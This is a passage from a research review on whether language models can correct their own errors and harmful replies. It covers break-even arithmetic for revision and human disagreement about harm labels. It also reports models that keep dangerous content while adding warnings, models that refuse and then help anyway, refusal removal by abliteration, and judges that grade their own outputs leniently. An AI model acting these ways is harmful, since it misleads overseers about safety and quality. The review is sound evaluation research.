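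For some problems, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding one. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that a long logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be extremely hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on SAT and other tasks, with no outside feedback. On SAT, self-correction removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and Mistral Large's from 35% to 65%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

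Results were much weaker on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains tended to be larger for kinds of question whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65, based on AI models' ratings of verifiability). Film recommendation, where no rule settles the answer, was among the kinds with little or no gain.

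This fits the exception Kamoi and colleagues had described. One of their examples is a request to name politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. They think few real tasks can be split into separate checks like this.

Mathematical proofs are a harder case for this claim. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that 12 prompts together enabled GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, to find all but 3 of the errors in 140 faulty proofs. But the researchers had searched for prompts that worked on those same proofs, which they already knew to be wrong, so their search depended on an outside signal even if the model's checking did not. By contrast, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the mistake in a student's solution even with a correct solution to compare it with.

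### When revision breaks even

Whether self-correction helps depends on how often the model fixes wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many answers were right to begin with. The calculation below is new to this report, but it uses the same accounting as a formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Let a be the share of answers that are good before revision, f the rate at which revision spoils good answers, and r the rate at which it repairs bad ones. The good answers afterwards are the ones that survived plus the ones that revision repaired:

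share good after revision = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting the original share, a, leaves a change of (1 − a)r − af. Revision therefore helps only when

(1 − a)r > af

A reviser that repairs 30% of bad answers and spoils only 2% of good ones can still lower overall quality if most answers are already good. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are good. The reviser repairs 15 of the 50 bad answers but spoils 19 of the good ones, so the share of good answers falls from 95% to 94.6%.

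Revision at these rates leaves accuracy unchanged when a = r / (r + f), or 93.75%. It raises accuracy that starts below that level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant from round to round. If that is right, repeated revision moves accuracy towards 93.75% from either side.

Measured rates also show that the effect of self-correction depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2%. Yet Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, because Llama3-8B corrected a larger share of its wrong answers (45% against 24%) and had many more of them to correct. At the rates in Tyen and colleagues' object-tracking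 results, correction would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

A developer can try to improve self-correction by changing the prompt, but Yang and colleagues found a trade-off. When they encouraged Llama3-8B to be critical, the share of its wrong answers that it corrected rose from 29% to 49% on average over three tasks, but the share of right answers it spoiled rose from 9% to 32%. Encouraging confidence lowered both.

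The more accurate a model is at the start, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before self-correction lowers its accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 started at 66% accuracy and corrected 27% of its errors, while DeepSeek started at 94% and corrected 17%, perhaps because the few errors that strong models make are harder to correct. By the break-even formula, GPT-3.5 could spoil almost 14% of its right answers without becoming less accurate overall, compared with only about 1% for DeepSeek.

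The same arithmetic applies to harm. Constitutional AI began with a chatbot that tended to comply with dangerous requests, so revision had many bad replies to repair. Claude Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to about 97% of harmful requests. If revision repaired 30% of the remaining replies, it would have to spoil fewer than 0.9% of the good ones to be worthwhile. This threshold treats every mistake as equally serious. A developer who considers a dangerous reply worse than a needless refusal could accept a higher rate, as long as the spoiled replies were merely unhelpful.

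### Models trained to check themselves

Huang and colleagues tested models that had little training in how to find their own mistakes. Since 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In a common version, the model earns a reward for correctly solving problems with known answers. In many of these chains, the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" and then rechecks an earlier step. Tsui counted such words in training data and found none in the typical example from ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in the typical examples from two large datasets written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

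In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found little sign that reasoning models succeed by catching their own errors. They studied what eight models did after first reaching an answer on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

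Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. More reflection in the training data raised accuracy by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Their method doesn't count corrections made before the first answer, so it probably understates how much models correct themselves. The later reflections still helped somewhat on average, whereas the reviews in Huang and colleagues' experiments made answers worse.

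Reasoning models are worse at correcting themselves when the answer can't be settled by calculation. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems, including law essays and humanities questions, and passed a response only if it met every item on a checklist. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's did not improve. When the researchers told the models which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

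The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without saying which items it had failed, and it reached 75.8%. They conclude that models can revise well but can't identify what needs fixing, much as Tyen and colleagues had found two years earlier. I suspect the contrast is somewhat inflated, because most of the checklists came from reference answers and an item could reveal part of the solution. There were also exceptions to the general failure, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gained 7.8 points on law without any help.

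Agents are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, so they can get new information by running tests. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents, which checked their work almost every time. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the last, far more than anything in Huang and colleagues' table. But when an agent's checks found no problem, its solution was correct only about half the time. The agent chooses its own tests, which may not cover mistakes it failed to anticipate.

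Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, also found that recovery depends on feedback from the environment. Agents fixing software often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the results of their commands exposed them. Agents doing other computer tasks tended to notice their mistakes but stay stuck.

Another model may not give good feedback either. Rahman and colleagues had six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read records of agents' work and find the first mistake. The best model found it in less than a third of cases. Stronger models released since then may do better. A much smaller model outperformed all six after the researchers trained it on mistakes that people had marked. When they used it to choose among an agent's attempts at one set of tasks, the success rate rose from 82% to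 90%.

### The missing answer key

Reasoning models are consistent with the claim that correction needs an outside signal. When a developer rewards a model for matching a known answer, that answer is an outside signal, supplied during training instead of during use. The model can then carry some of the benefit over to new problems where nobody supplies the answer.

The method works best where correct answers are easy to obtain. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) points out that in mathematics, science, engineering and code, a program can check many intermediate claims by calculating a value or running a test. Kamoi and colleagues warn that many other tasks have no good automatic way to score a response, which reinforcement learning requires, and judging harm is mostly such a task.

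Huang and colleagues acknowledge that safety may be different, because a model may recognise an inappropriate reply more easily than a flaw in its reasoning. If so, self-critique could work for harm without an answer key; otherwise, training a model to catch its own harmful replies will depend on verdicts from people or an AI judge.

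## The case that there is no single human judgment to replace

Some researchers doubt that there is a single human standard of harm for a model to meet, although supporters of AI labels and sceptics of self-correction both assume one. People disagree about which responses are harmful, and their labels depend on who they are and what instructions they received. If that is right, a claim that an AI judge agrees with humans 80% of the time is incomplete without saying which humans gave the labels and what instructions they followed.

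### A hundred raters for each conversation

Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show whether a dissenting label is a mistake or a view that many people share. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more ratings per item, for conversations drawn from about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. Raters in the United States and India labeled 990 of these conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. Another 123 raters, all in the United States, each labeled the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups in this second set cannot be due to the groups seeing different conversations.

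Raters in the second set answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and other policy breaches. A single "yes" meant the reply was rated unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 57 women and 47 men. Of these 104 raters, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Just over 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

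White raters were the most likely to give the same answer as one another and multiracial raters the least likely, while Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that race, gender and age affect ratings in combination, and that their effects also depend on the conversation's content.

Google's trust and safety experts, who write the guidelines for raters, also labeled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. An AI judge that copied the experts perfectly would therefore agree with the crowd just 66% of the time, and would seem to raise far too many false alarms. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the two sets of labels and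 argue against treating the experts' labels as the truth by default.

### Five models and 112 raters

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the same 350 conversations to see how close models come to the average person. They removed only 11 of the 123 raters, leaving 112. Even the decision about who was careless affects what "the human view" is. Five models that were current in 2024 rated each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). The researchers then correlated these ratings with the share of people who had called the reply unsafe. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

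People had given yes-or-no answers, so the researchers also converted the models' ratings into "safe" or "unsafe" for a fairer comparison. They tested each model with and without a short written analysis before the rating.

| Correlation with the average human rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating only, 1–5 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
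| Rating only, safe/unsafe | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Analysis first, 1–5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Analysis first, safe/unsafe | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The median rater's correlation with the average was 0.51. GPT-4's best safe/unsafe result was 0.59, higher than about four-fifths of the individual raters. But the average of three randomly chosen raters reached 0.72, and the averages of two random halves of the raters correlated with each other at 0.95.

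These human figures are what we would expect if any two raters correlated at about 0.26 and pooling cancelled out their individual quirks. By the Spearman–Brown formula for pooled ratings, GPT-4's 0.59 makes it worth about one and a half randomly chosen raters. That conversion is new to this report and assumes raters are interchangeable, which is not quite true. Even with that caveat, a model can do better than a typical rater and still be a poor substitute for a panel of three.

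The 0.95 also means the crowd's average is stable, so random human error explains little of GPT-4's disagreement with it. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most people had called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot gave advice on a sensitive subject. One user asked what to do about a cough and the chatbot recommended tea, which 63% of raters considered unsafe. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people had accepted. In 15 of these the chatbot had voiced a stereotype, sometimes a flattering one, or failed to object to a user's prejudice. Movva and colleagues think a revised prompt might remove some of these differences.

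They also checked whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. For each of ten combinations of race and gender, they compared GPT-4's correlation with that group to its correlation with random sets of the same number of raters. No group stood out, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment because the groups were small. For Latina women, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been within the range expected by chance. How well individuals matched GPT-4 also varied about as much within a group as across the whole pool.

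In a final test, GPT-4 had to predict whether white raters or raters of another race had found a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions were almost unrelated to the real differences.

### How much a rater's background explains

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for interactions between traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

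People evidently have consistent standards that their demographics mostly don't predict. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 example ratings for 100 of the prompts and had it predict individual people's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 25 points when the examples were average ratings and 20 points when they were the person's own. Part of the improvement may be trivial, though, since the model could learn that one person simply uses higher numbers than another.

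Some ratings may not reflect any standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined the same data and found that differently worded requests with the same dangerous meaning could receive ratings 100 points apart. Such disagreement is a reason to improve the question or find better-informed raters, and there is little reason to respect it as a difference in values.

### Researchers and clinicians

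Expertise does not remove the disagreement. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were not a representative sample. Their largest preference model, trained only to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. The workers were also a narrow group. At one stage about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers selected workers mainly for writing quality, not for how well their labels matched other people's.

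Clinicians agree somewhat more often. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental distress and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI gives no chance-corrected figure, so it is hard to know how much of this agreement is due to chance.

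*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after practising together and discussing their differences for 90 minutes. Across all the scales, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between responses, and the rest came from the raters.

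Psychiatrists rating whether a response was clear about the chatbot's limits agreed less often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20). Two psychiatrists consistently applied clear but different rules. One gave 92% of responses a 2 because the responses didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be providing therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

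Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect clinical philosophies that averaging cannot reconcile. I find this convincing for the scale on limits and less so for the others. Ratings typically differed from the three psychiatrists' average by only about half a point, and reliability looks poor when the responses are all of similar quality, as those from recent models may be. The researchers also stress that disagreement was high on suicide, where one might hope for consensus. The average deviation there was 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention deficit disorder, a statistically significant but small difference.

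### What Anthropic told its labelers

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of labelers, and a change of instructions complicates the main result of Constitutional AI. That experiment's chatbot trained on human labels used harm comparisons that Anthropic had collected earlier. Workers had picked the more harmful of two replies, as they also did for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). A reply such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful one, so it usually counted as the better reply in the training data. Chatbots trained on these labels became evasive, and some early versions urged users to seek therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

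Because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the data after the first turn also contained little guidance on how to handle a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, which they called "hostage negotiation", but their labels only taught it what to avoid.

When the researchers tested Constitutional AI, they changed the question by telling evaluators to prefer an explained objection to an evasion if both were equally harmless. In the prison example, an evaluator who was asked only about harm could reasonably prefer the chatbot that declined to respond, because a refusal contains nothing to object to. Under the new instruction, the same evaluator should choose the Constitutional AI model's answer if it is equally harmless.

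In the earlier work, the chatbot trained on human harm labels scored far higher on harmlessness than the purely helpful one. The gap was much smaller in the new tests, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the instruction lowered the first chatbot's score and raised the second's. The harmlessness score of the chatbot trained on human labels also fell in the later stages of its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. On a separate scale that measured only how harmful its replies were, it became safer as training went on.

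The comparison between AI and human labels was therefore not quite like for like. The human labels came from workers who considered only harm, while the AI labels came from a model whose principles also covered tone. The final evaluators, who came from a different labor platform than those workers, penalised evasiveness, which the human labels had encouraged. Bai and colleagues disclose all this, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of using AI labels from the effect of asking a better question. To separate the two, they would have needed people to relabel the same pairs under the new instruction.

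In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the final raters judged only whether each response was harmless, and the chatbot trained on AI labels still won clearly. A penalty for evasiveness therefore cannot explain every such result.

### The ceiling on agreement

If people disagree with one another, even an excellent judge will often disagree with any one of them. The calculation below is new to this report. Suppose that raters label responses as harmful or harmless, that each rater matches the majority view 85% of the time, and that they depart from it independently of one another. Two raters agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

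0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

If two raters each depart from the majority view on 15% of yes-or-no harm judgments, independently of each other, they agree 74.5% of the time. A judge that always predicted the majority view would agree with either rater 85% of the time. It could reach 100% only by learning that rater's personal quirks.

A developer might report that a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. At 74.5%, this would be true of a judge that got the majority view wrong on 15% of responses, just as a single rater does. If x is the share of responses on which the judge matches the majority, then:

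agreement with one rater = 0.85x + 0.15(1 − x)

A judge that reached 80% agreement would have passed the human level but would still disagree with the majority on about one response in 14.

The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling on how often a judge could agree with one member of a real group. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they departed from a shared majority view independently, each would have matched that view 82% to 87% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with a single clinician no more often than that. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers was 63%, which would put the ceiling at about 75%.

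Real disagreements tend to cluster on difficult responses, which changes the result. Suppose everyone agrees on 70% of responses and the other 30% divide people evenly. Each rater is still on the majority side 85% of the time on average, but two raters now also agree 85% of the time, so human agreement is already at the ceiling. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing a judge with a panel. In the first example, the majority of three raters would match the wider majority about 94% of the time, which makes it much easier to tell a good judge from a perfect one.

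### Harms that most people recognise

Studies of disagreement tend to use material that provokes it. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts for PluriHarms, and the DICES conversations were attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Neither dataset can show how often people disagree about ordinary responses. Even within PluriHarms, people disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm and less about those towards the ends of the scale.

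People often agree about whether a post is hate speech. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) used three collections of social media posts in which three people labeled each post. All three agreed on 87% of posts in the Spanish collection and on 69% and 70% in the two English ones. Between a quarter and a third of the posts counted as hate speech, so people labeling at random at those rates would have been unanimous only about 40% of the time. Average kappa between pairs of people, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. Consensus also varies by type of harm. This may partly explain why the best AI judge in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) agreed with people 78% of the time on child sexual abuse material, while no AI judge reached 60% on self-harm.

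Clear instructions can produce agreement where intuition does not. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for good responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Human raters who were not specialists reached substantial agreement when they applied these criteria. This shows that people can apply the same rule, which a developer needs in order to check an AI judge, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen that rule. Adding a line to the psychiatrists' rubric about reminding users that they are talking to an AI might have removed much of the disagreement over limits, but whoever wrote the line would have had to decide which psychiatrist was right.

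Disagreement among people does not make a model's own standard acceptable either. Each person in DICES was one of more than a hundred raters, whereas a model that labels training data applies its standard to every comparison. GPT-4 judged advice more leniently than the crowd did and stereotypes more strictly. That combination could be defensible, but there is no sign that anyone chose it. A developer can instead adopt a written safety policy or name the group whose judgment counts, which lets others dispute the choice.

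A single AI label can also hide disagreement about a response. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot said that it couldn't find a good joke about white people and asked the user for one. In another, it answered a dismissive remark about the Holocaust by asking what the Holocaust was. Among human raters, 47% called the first reply unsafe and 46% called the second unsafe. GPT-4 rated the first 1, completely safe, and the second 4, on the unsafe side of the scale.

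## Whether self-critique recognises harm or only rewrites the text

A model that criticises its own text should at least catch clearly harmful replies, even if people may dispute borderline ones. Its poor record of self-critique in mathematics does not settle whether it can, because harm may be easier to recognise than a flaw in reasoning.

Successful self-correction is harder to interpret for harm than for mathematics, though. A model has to do a sum to correct it, but it can make almost any reply safer by refusing, softening the language or adding a warning, whether or not it has noticed what was wrong. A fall in harm after self-critique therefore doesn't by itself show that the critique found anything wrong.

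### Revising without a critique

Bai and colleagues tested whether Constitutional AI needed its critiques. The chatbot either criticised its reply and then rewrote it, or rewrote it directly. The researchers tested models of several sizes and scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human harm comparisons. Small models' revisions scored as more harmless when the models wrote a critique first. The researchers saw no noticeable difference for large models, although according to their chart caption, critiqued revisions always scored slightly higher.

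The researchers also read samples from their largest model. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. They kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the revision hardly depends on the critique, because reading the critique would then reveal little about why the text changed.

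The wording of the requests may explain how a bad critique can precede a good revision. The researchers asked the model to identify specific ways in which its last reply was harmful, which presumes harm, and then to remove all harmful content. They had also selected for harmful replies, since every prompt came from red teaming and every first reply came from a chatbot that tended to comply. A model that found fault with everything would do well here, so the experiment cannot distinguish it from a model that recognises harm.

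Another weakness is that a preference model, not a person, scored the two kinds of revision. The model was trained on labels that favoured evasive replies, and Bai and colleagues warn that its scores become less reliable at the high end. Its scores rose through all four rounds of revision, although the researchers saw little improvement in the later rounds. Helpfulness scores from a separate preference model fell.

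### Gains on bias and toxicity

Ganguli and colleagues named this ability "moral self-correction" in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They asked models to make sure their answers were unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. According to *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* by Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), the instruction worked in models with at least 22 billion parameters, and its effect depended on the amount of training as well as on size. That threshold no longer holds, since later researchers got the same kind of improvement from a safety-trained model with 3.8 billion parameters.

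Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used two standard tests:

- BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. The researchers kept only the questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown", and naming either group reveals a bias.
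- RealToxicity gives the model the beginning of a sentence, often an offensive one, and measures the toxicity of what it writes next.

For self-correction, the model received a general instruction to avoid stereotypes or toxic language and tried again over several rounds. For external feedback, a separate DeepSeek chat model commented on each answer without giving its own. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B.

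| Mistral-7B | No correction | Self-correction | Self-correction with written reasoning | Feedback from another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased answers about age | 58.6% | 87.0% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Unbiased answers about disability | 69.4% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| Unbiased answers about religion | 89.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.022 |

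These results are very different from those for mathematics. Self-correction improved all 12 measures, 11 for bias and one for toxicity. External feedback still did better than plain self-correction on all of them, and the difference was largest for toxicity, which fell by 58% with feedback and 19% without.

The bias results, however, are weaker evidence than they appear. The right answer is always "unknown", so a model could score 100% by choosing it every time, without recognising a single stereotype. When the researchers replaced the feedback with a bare statement that the answer was unknown, Mistral-7B scored at least 99.7% on each of the four kinds of bias they tested. The first prompt also contained no warning about stereotypes, so part of the gain probably comes from better instructions rather than correction. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in earlier studies of reasoning.

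The researchers then tested directly whether a model could recognise toxicity. They showed it two responses it had written in different rounds of the same attempt to reduce toxicity, and asked which was less toxic. They reasoned that if the model had reduced toxicity by recognising it, it should choose correctly at least as often as it had succeeded in reducing toxicity. Mistral-7B chose correctly less often than that, whichever self-correction method it had used. On BBQ, they asked it to name the stereotyped group in each question. For four of six kinds of bias, it did worse with the self-correction conversation in its context than without it.

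So these models could detoxify responses more often than they could identify the less toxic of two. The comparison is rough, because detoxifying succeeded if the last response was less toxic than the first, while the quiz used any two responses from the sequence. Two late responses may be almost equally mild, so failing to rank them does not show much. Mistral-7B also ranked toxicity clearly better with the earlier conversation than without it. Given that result, the researchers' statement that models have "little to no sensitivity" to differences between their own responses is too strong. But if rewriting depends on recognising toxicity, the gap between the two is still hard to explain.

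### How an instruction changes the text

One explanation is that the rewriting is superficial. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues examined Mistral-7B's hidden states, the numbers the model computes at each layer. They trained a small classifier on toxic and ordinary comments to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to toxicity. Self-correction moved the hidden states in later layers only slightly away from toxicity, from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the feed-forward layers, which other researchers have described as the model's store of knowledge, moved towards bias. The researchers concluded that the instruction to self-correct gives the model a shortcut to acceptable words and leaves the immoral content inside it mostly unchanged.

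But nobody knows how far the numbers would move in a model that did recognise the harm. A small shift might be enough to change the next word.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that a moral instruction activates concepts such as non-toxicity, which reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write. Its responses then vary less from round to round until they settle. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, settled within about six rounds, on average, when removing toxicity, and after one round on multiple-choice questions about bias.

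This explains why repeated correction stops changing the text better than it explains why the text becomes harmless. When the same researchers inserted immoral instructions at the second, fifth and eighth rounds, Zephyr's hidden states moved towards toxicity at once, despite the earlier moral instructions. When every instruction was immoral, the hidden states settled in a toxic state. A model can evidently stabilise in a harmful state as well as a harmless one, depending on its instructions.

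In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked six small models to revise toxic text to be respectful and, in other runs, to revise ordinary text to be offensive. Nearly all of the effect came in the first round. The average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's text fell from 0.57 to 0.19 after one request to clean it up, and to 0.15 after four. In the other runs, one request for offensive text raised average toxicity from 0.02 to 0.78.

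They measured how each instruction had changed the model's hidden states and found that the change pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. A request to be more concise had a much weaker effect of this kind. They then added the change directly to the hidden states, without any instruction, while the model was writing its first response. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the written instruction did, at the best settings they tried.

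That experiment is the best evidence that a model can produce cleaner text without finding a fault in an earlier version, because there was no earlier version. It also counts against part of the argument about small shifts, since a push in the right direction did change what the models wrote. The explanations can be combined: an instruction pushes the model towards a kind of text, most of the change happens immediately, and the result then settles. The model could be recognising harm as it does this, but it wouldn't need to.

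Toxicity scores can miss harm, as an example from the same experiments shows. The model had to complete a sentence that began with the narrator punching someone's "child-sized temples". Its first version scored 0.975 for toxicity. The revision scored 0.001, although the narrator still punches a child, who recoils in panic and struggles to reach safety. The model couldn't remove the blow because the opening words were fixed, but a measure that gives this sentence almost the lowest possible score is measuring its tone. Advice on making a weapon can be polite, so these tests are weak evidence of whether a model would notice the danger in it.

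### Missed harm and added warnings

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on dangerous requests instead of offensive sentences. They used 90 prompts, 15 from each of six categories of harm. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse with abliteration, which deletes a single direction from the hidden states. Each model then answered the prompt, criticised its answer and rewrote it. Unlike the request for criticism in Constitutional AI, theirs asked whether the answer was harmful, so the model could answer "no".

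The two models based on Meta's Llama improved most. One of them, a reasoning model made by training Llama on DeepSeek-R1's output, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques failed to detect the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

The ordinary Llama model, by contrast, often identified the harm correctly but then added warnings to the answer and left the dangerous content in place. Its revisions would have been bad training data, even though a human reader would have found its critiques useful. The reasoning model failed in both ways. A developer who saw only the final harm rate would not know whether to improve the critique step or the revision step.

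Removing the refusals may have damaged some models' ability to recognise harm. On a test of everyday moral judgment, Qwen-2.5's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while Llama's fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen-2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but it still got 82% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities right, down from 90%. It had kept most of its knowledge but failed to use it in open-ended criticism, much like the models that Tsui found could correct a user's mistake but not their own. There were only 15 prompts per category, too few to read much into the differences between categories, but the two kinds of failure are clear enough in the texts.

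Much stronger models can also identify a danger and then contribute to it. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as grooming, surveillance and emotional dependence on a chatbot. A panel of three AI judges, tuned to match labels from parents and clinicians, marked 58% of GPT-5.4's replies as unacceptable, compared with 21.7% for the newer GPT-5.5 and 2.3% for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.4 typically failed by refusing and then offering an alternative that still helped with the harmful request. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to use the names of nearby wifi networks to work out where a photo had been taken, then explained how to look the networks up.

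Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. One failing reply from GPT-5.4 refused to help with grooming, then advised keeping all communication on public, moderated channels. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues object that this advice resembled the original plan. The models were also answering users rather than criticising drafts, but the pattern is the same as with Llama's added warnings. A model that correctly identifies a danger in its critique may still write an unsafe revision.

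### Whether models go easy on their own work

Self-critique is also weaker if a model rates its own text more favourably than other text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), defining it as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than others' when people consider them equally good. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other models' better than chance.

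Much of the apparent bias of models toward their own answers has since turned out to have other causes. A good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also approve a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for judges' inability to solve the problem, and only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remain statistically significant. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference in four models that revised text to meet instructions a program could check.

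Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did find it, in some judges. Twelve models decided whether responses met specific criteria, and the researchers compared how often each judge passed a response that should have failed:

leniency ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

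A ratio of 1 means that a judge treats its own output the same as other models' output. On programming problems, where tests determine the right verdict, GPT-5's ratio was 20. But GPT-5 was also 97% accurate overall, so it probably excused very few failures by other models, and a few errors about its own code could produce a ratio that large. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Nine of the twelve judges fell between 0.9 and 1.2, and Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself than on other models, at 0.71.

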